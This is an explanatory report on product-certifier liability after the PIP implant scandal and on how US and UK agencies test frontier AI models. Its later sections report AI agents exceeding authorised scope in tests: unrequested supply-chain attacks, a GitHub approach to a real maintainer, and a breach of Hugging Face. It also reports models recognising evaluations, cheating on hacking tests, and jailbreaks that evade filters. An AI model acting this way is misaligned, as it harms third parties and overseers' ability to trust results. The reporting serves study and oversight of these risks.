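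Directive 93/42, the law in force at the time, let a manufacturer qualify for a certificate largely through its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking its products. The notified body reviewed those procedures and returned periodically to see whether the firm followed them. For the riskiest devices, it also examined the design. It could refuse or withdraw a certificate, but it did not routinely have to test the devices.

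A notified body that is stricter than its competitors may lose customers to them. Boeing's certification staff faced a similar conflict of interest, but they depended on a single employer, whereas a notified body has other clients and a reputation to protect.

### What TÜV inspected

According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP submitted the design of its silicone implants on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. The design specified a medical silicone gel made by the American company NuSil.

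PIP had been using a cheaper gel in many of its implants since October 2002. TÜV's auditors visited repeatedly between November 2004 and February 2009, and checked the purchasing department each time. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, but it had not falsified its records of NuSil purchases. These showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

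The commercial court in Toulon, where many of the women sued, found that TÜV had warned PIP before each visit and had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

### How the fraud came to light

Inspectors from the French health products agency found the unapproved gel during a visit on 16 and 17 March 2010. By then the implants were rupturing at an abnormal rate. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The health ministry recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

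In 2016 a French court convicted PIP's managers of fraud. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

Estimates of the number of women affected vary widely. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) reports that PIP sold about half a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84% of its output, to 64 countries. Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for the victims, put the number of women at 400,000 in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The two figures are hard to reconcile because most women receive two implants, so half a million implants would mean roughly 250,000 women.

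PIP had no money to compensate the patients. A French appeal court ordered PIP's insurer, Allianz, to compensate 29 patients, but rejected the claims of two women who had their operations in Italy and Canada, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. For most of the others, TÜV was the best remaining source of compensation.

### *Schmitt*: the duty to follow up warning signs

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. She had no contract with TÜV, so under German law she had to show that it had broken a rule meant to protect people like her. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the device directive required.

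The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect patients.

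The EU Court of Justice left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties. National courts could not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, noted that the ruling sent the question of direct liability "firmly back to the national courts".

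### German and French judgments

Before *Schmitt* reached the EU court, every German court that had considered TÜV's liability had rejected it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the Federal Court of Justice found no proven warning sign that TÜV should have followed up. In February 2020 the same court accepted that a notified body could owe damages to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim against TÜV back to a lower court.

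The French courts disagreed with one another for a decade:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Held TÜV liable and ordered advance payments |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Cleared TÜV |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | Held TÜV liable |
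| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Held TÜV liable for a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the findings of fault but overturned parts of both 2021 rulings |
| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | Set final compensation for 371 women |

TÜV had paid €5.8 million in advances to about 1,700 women by the time the appeal court cleared it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). The women then had to repay the money, Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reported.

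TÜV argued that it could not have detected the fraud. Professional standards called for auditors to check samples of a firm's records, not to reconcile all its purchases with its output. Reconciling them would have meant separating one gel from many other materials and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also said that PIP's silicone implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' between 2002 and 2007, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009.

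These points are fair for a year in which purchases merely looked low, but much less convincing for 2004, when PIP greatly increased production and bought none of the only gel it was allowed to use. In 2021 the Aix court found this mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and found that such a visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have revealed the problem. The Cour de cassation upheld that reasoning.

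A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also criticised the auditors. They had found serious and repeated departures from PIP's approved procedures for sterilisation and complaint handling. But they played down these problems, recommended keeping the certificate and became increasingly close to the company. The auditors worked for TÜV's French subsidiary, which was therefore liable too.

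*Schmitt* could make it legally safer for notified bodies to check less. TÜV was at fault partly because its auditors had checked the purchasing department and missed what the records showed. A notified body that had never looked at those records might have had a better defence, since it had no general duty to examine them.

### What TÜV has to pay

The two appeal courts disagreed about when TÜV's liability began. The Aix court made it pay for implants dating back to April 2001, before the fraud started. The Paris court held it liable from September 2006, although the suspicious records dated from 2004. The Cour de cassation overturned both decisions on this point as self-contradictory, along with the awards that depended on them. The Aix awards included €3,000 for each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation sent the Aix case to the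 Lyon appeal court.

In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation accepted claims from women outside the EU, because the CE mark had led them to trust the implants too. It also allowed women whose implants had not ruptured to claim compensation for the anxiety of learning that the implants contained an industrial gel and that health authorities recommended regular medical checks and, in some countries, removal.

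On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to their lawyer, quoted in Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Of these women, 341 were British. Earlier payments had been advances, paid while doctors assessed the women's injuries. The lawyer expected a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

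Even if every woman had received the maximum, the judgment would have cost TÜV only €17.4 million. In 2018 the same lawyer had estimated a total of €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women. TÜV will probably end up paying far less, because many women never sued and the courts will not hold it responsible for implants sold before it should have noticed the fraud.

In Shavell's model, liability gives a firm little reason to be careful if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Holding a solvent certifier liable partly solves this problem, because the certifier has a financial reason to look for dangers its client might ignore. The certifier may also charge more or refuse risky clients, including some with useful products. The French rulings came too late to affect how TÜV audited PIP, so they are not evidence of how well this incentive works.

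### The 2017 device regulation

The scandal helped lead to tougher European rules, as Medical Xpress noted. Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the device directive in May 2021, kept private notified bodies but told them much more precisely what to check:

- A notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year, and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.
- During the unannounced visit, it must test samples of the devices or of unfinished products from the production line.
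- For the riskiest devices, it must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices.
- As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The rule on quantities could have exposed PIP at the audit of November 2004. It also reduces the awkward side effect of *Schmitt*, because a notified body can no longer protect itself by ignoring purchase records when a check is appropriate. The unannounced visits are a weaker safeguard. At least one would have fallen within the more than seven years of PIP's fraud, but a firm could still sell defective implants for almost five years before an inspector arrived.

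National authorities and the Commission now supervise notified bodies more closely, and independent experts review some assessments of the riskiest implants. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for potential claims, in proportion to the device's risk and the firm's size. This cover would have helped PIP's patients, though a small firm's cover might still run out after a worldwide scandal.

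### The new Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The European Parliament and Council's new directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination alone.

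The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. For example, if the law requires an infusion pump to sound an alarm when its battery is low, a patient injured when the pump stops without warning can use the missing alarm as evidence of a defect.

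The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

Compliance helps a manufacturer much less. The court considers the relevant safety rules when deciding how much safety the public could expect, so a firm can point out that it followed them. But compliance is a complete defence only if complying caused the defect. The manufacturer would escape liability if the law required the pump to use a particular dosing formula and that formula was dangerous, but not if the manufacturer wrote the formula itself and a notified body certified the pump without spotting the error.

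The American *Restatement* is harsher on a firm that breaks a safety rule, because it treats the breach as proof of a defect, while under the EU directive the breach creates only a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer can rebut.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. Passing an official test would not prove this, because the tester might have missed a defect that other experts could have found.

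A software manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An examination before sale could not have covered such an update.

Member states may not cap or exclude liability under the directive, so they could not give manufacturers the kind of protection that the SAFETY Act gives sellers of anti-terrorism technology.

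The directive would still not guarantee compensation in another case like PIP's. It can make importers liable when a manufacturer is outside the EU, and distributors liable if they cannot identify a responsible firm or their own supplier. Neither rule would help patients whose manufacturer was a known but bankrupt French company. The directive does not make notified bodies liable, so patients would again have to sue them under national law. It lets governments set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

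Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. With two months left, it is too early to know how many will miss the deadline. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private firm. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a claimant might still be unable to rely on the new presumptions.

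## How governments test frontier AI models, and what testing has changed

American and British officials test many frontier AI models before release, but only because the developers let them. These tests have led developers to fix specific flaws. In June 2026, however, the US government forced a model off the market after a private company's researchers reported a problem. It used export controls because it had no power to approve or refuse AI models.

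### Agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body created under President Biden, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The companies would share major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. The institute tested two of the models jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI published the results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

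The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and continued the testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A released model normally refuses to help someone break into a bank's network, so testing it might measure little except refusals. With the modified version, testers can see what a criminal might get from the model after getting around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

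CAISI announced no minimum testing period and no right to delay a release, and it described any product improvements as voluntary. Most of the results are not public. The centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST, took the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* in autumn 2026. Its web page under that name features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and NIST also lists an evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI can test such models without the developer's cooperation, so it risks less by publishing what it finds.

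### The June order and the August framework

By spring 2026 officials were worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws, and the administration was considering a review system for them. *Kicking the Tires*, a think-tank commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation in May 2026, argued that the president had no clear authority to make developers submit to vetting but could set up a voluntary testing period under existing law. Developers might accept it to avoid a public backlash and head off stricter rules.

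President Trump chose voluntary testing in his 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive it early.

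The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, the lobbying firm BGR reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump's order explicitly does not authorise officials to require a licence or pre-release approval. It also gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return for taking part.

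*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, agencies completed the framework by the August deadline. The framework covers only cybersecurity, so a developer could complete the process without anyone checking whether its model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. CAISI's own work, however, also covers biological and chemical weapons.

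### What the British institute tests

The British government set up AISI in 2023. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release, but it publishes far more. Its researchers study what models can do, how persuasive they are, how well their safeguards resist attack, and whether they would sabotage safety research.

In spring 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI used 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, including attacks on websites and cryptography. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

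Researchers also gave GPT-5.5 a simulated company network to break into, which required 32 steps. Digital Today reported that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, because the sample is so small. No model completed a separate simulated attack on industrial control systems.

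AISI's September 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra tested whether the model would attack targets it had not been told to attack. Researchers used a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

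OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reached a more favourable conclusion, that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reported that OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Both results can be right, because a model can misbehave less often overall and still be more dangerous in a particular situation. The cases OpenAI flagged involved office software, databases and scheduled automations, whereas AISI tested for one kind of attack with the filters off. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published its account.

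| Arrangement | Who started it | What testers get | Time allowed | Are results public? | Can testers block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 agreements | US AI Safety Institute | Major new models, before and after release | None announced | Some | No |
| May 2026 agreements | CAISI | The same, often with safeguards reduced or removed | None announced | Few | No |
| June order and August framework | The president | Models above the NSA's hacking threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The test is classified | No |
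| AISI testing | British government | Pre-release models, sometimes with filters off | No fixed period | Often | No |

### Flaws that developers fixed

In 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of its session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

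AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said government testers had found a way to encode harmful requests so that its filters missed them, and that it had redesigned the system instead of blocking only that method. AISI described its work with both companies as voluntary.

The companies' accounts describe specific flaws, and a firm has little reason to invent a story about outsiders hijacking its product, though it does have an interest in presenting these partnerships as a success. The testers did not need the power to block releases because the developers wanted to fix the flaws and could do so without withdrawing the product. Fixing flaws is much less demanding than giving up a profitable release, and no developer has announced cancelling one because of a CAISI or AISI finding.

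### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, which used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block potentially dangerous requests. Before the launch, US officials, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

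On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic understood this to be the reason for the letter. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick gave a broader reason, which was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

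### The legal power behind it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers exports that might help foreign military intelligence. 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

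*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why a court might have rejected this use of the power. If a firm releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats that as an export to his home country. But a Fable user only sends a question and receives an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

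Commerce could reply that a foreign firm can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a huge number of its answers. The essay compares this with compiled software, from which an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code. Even so, the regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Section 744.22 also covers a defined set of countries, whereas Lutnick had restricted access for foreigners of every nationality.

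On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, raised questions about the new use of the power. The company Legion Legaltech sued five days later. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to.

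Even if the letter was lawful, export controls are a clumsy way to keep an unsafe model off the market. They restrict who may use the model, and American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, even if the model was dangerous to them.

### What changed before Fable returned

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right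 to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's own measurement. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

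These changes probably did not make the public much safer. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several of Anthropic's own weaker models. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used one of those. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market, and Commerce did not publish its own assessment for outsiders to compare with Anthropic's.

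Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI delayed the wider release. After what had happened to Anthropic, a developer would have good reason to agree. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. He opposes pre-release approval but thinks a process created by Congress would at least require public reasons and allow appeals.

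Anthropic's position is fairly close to his. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a clear, fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### What a test can miss

No agency has published a pass mark for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The NSA's threshold only determines which models are capable enough to examine. A developer therefore cannot know in advance what result would satisfy the government, and an injured person cannot cite a standard that the model failed.

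As a partial remedy, Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would grade each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests of other models were accurate, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability. Officials could use the scale to decide when to react to a jailbreak, but not to determine whether a whole model was ready for release.

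Testers also have limited time and computing power. The American and British institutes described their joint 2024 findings as preliminary, partly for this reason. AISI has since found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Testers with a month and a modest budget could therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI told readers to consider the test results alongside its findings on whether Astra recognises evaluations.

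Cheating can distort results in the other direction, making a model seem more capable than it is. In a hacking test, for example, a model might find a stored answer instead of breaking into the target. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Harm before release

Testing can itself cause harm. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI had AI agents attempt a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the hacking filters on OpenAI's model.

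AISI reported that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

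AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It then tightened controls on internet access and added monitoring that can stop an agent during a test, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Developers' own tests had more serious results. Earlier in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

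Testing a model just before release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm. Product liability also fits it poorly, because the developer may not yet have been selling the model that injured the victim. The victim would probably have to sue for negligence, for example by arguing that the developer should have isolated its agents properly. If an American agency had run the test, the immunity in *Varig* might protect its decisions about how much isolation to require.

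### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft, which had signed an agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists four commitments:

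- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems unexpectedly.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the team and the auditor.

The controls apply during training, so they could catch some dangers that a test at release would miss. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor has the same conflict of interest as a European notified body.

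On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Clayton may let the industry create its own organisation to set safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

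Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said in October that the government would not simply accept companies' word that they had done their safety work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action, MeriTalk reported. He did not announce a new law to support this, and he pointed to existing product liability law as one way developers would answer for harm. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman also helps lead the Force, could act against a company that misled customers about an audit, but that would not make the company's model safer.

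CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the Force and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord nonbinding.

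The auditors are therefore due to start up to a month before the companies must have minimum standards in place for them to check. The announced deadlines include no date for publishing an audit and no penalty for a company that fails one.

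## Liability terms proposed for tested AI models

Completing a government test does not protect an AI developer from lawsuits in the United States. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing offers no such protection, and Congress has not passed a law that does. Developers have asked for better terms, but their proposals often combine requests that would affect an injured person very differently. Government testing by itself would not reduce the compensation that person could recover, but a limit on damages could reduce it greatly. A federal law that overrides state AI regulation could also do so, if courts read it as broadly as they have read the preemption clause for medical devices.

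### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the Commerce Department on national security evaluations. In return, developers would get liability protections and relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781. OpenAI included preemption of state rules on frontier model security among the liability protections, so it is unclear whether it also wanted immunity from injury suits.

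By June 2026 OpenAI supported compulsory testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law clause by clause. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline. The law would also preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks".

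The blueprint calls for accountability for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors". Khan describes this as a general position rather than a legal standard. OpenAI did not specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would be a complete defence or only evidence of care. The word "blanket" also leaves room for narrower safe harbors.

Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, proposing testing modelled on the FAA's and a government power to block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress, which would create a much narrower power, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing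 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

| Proposal | Testing | State regulation | Injury suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary, with the Commerce Department | Preempt rules on frontier model security | Unspecified "liability protections" |
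| OpenAI, June 2026 | Compulsory CAISI evaluation | Preempt rules on the same frontier safety risks | No blanket safe harbour |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers test their models, and registered outside evaluators review them | Override some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | No protection among the terms that Baker Botts lists |

Khan worries most about the order in which Congress might adopt OpenAI's proposals. Congress could preempt state laws immediately, but CAISI has no agreed way to measure some of the dangers it would have to assess, such as a model escaping human control. For several years, developers might then face neither the state rules nor a working federal test. Lawsuits would matter more in that period, unless the preemption clause blocked them too.

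### Illinois: protection for publishing a safety plan

OpenAI backed a much more explicit liability shield in Illinois. Under SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), but its model would not have to pass a test.

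Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that the liability shield would apply when a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. It would cover cases in which someone used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill contained no measure to enforce the safety plan.

A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by making an agreement with a federal agency that met certain conditions. A testing agreement with CAISI might have been enough, in which case signing it would have protected the developer whatever the tests found.

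Under the Illinois bill's threshold, if a developer's carelessness contributed to an attack that seriously injured 99 people, they could all sue, but none of them could if the attack injured one more person. In Shavell's model, a firm already takes too little care over harms larger than its assets, and the bill would remove the remaining incentive to take care in many of those cases.

A reasonable argument for limiting liability for catastrophes is that one verdict could bankrupt a firm whose product benefits millions of people. Congress limits liability for nuclear accidents partly for this reason, but it also requires reactor operators to buy insurance and fund an industry pool, which together provide about $16 billion for victims. The official synopsis of SB 3444 mentions no insurance requirement or compensation fund.

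OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

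In April, when the bill was in a Senate committee, experts told Fortune that it was unlikely to pass. Two months later, OpenAI's federal blueprint cited a different Illinois bill, SB 315, as part of the foundation for national legislation.

Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The threshold for its catastrophic risk reporting system would be 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the number in SB 3444.

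In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill similar to the Illinois shield. It would protect developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems. Developers would have to publish documentation about the model's design and limitations, and would lose protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. As in Illinois, they would not have to pass a test to qualify. A doctor who relied on the system could still be liable to the patient, so the patient might still be compensated.

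### California: from a defence to evidence

California's SB 813 originally offered liability protection for AI models and applications that passed a review by private certifiers. The state attorney general would have authorised the certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each certifier would have needed a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would have withdrawn certificates from models that stopped meeting its requirements.

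The law firm Pillsbury described an early version that gave certified developers an affirmative defence in suits over personal injury and property damage. The only exception Pillsbury listed was intentional misconduct. On that description, even a very careless certified developer could have avoided paying damages.

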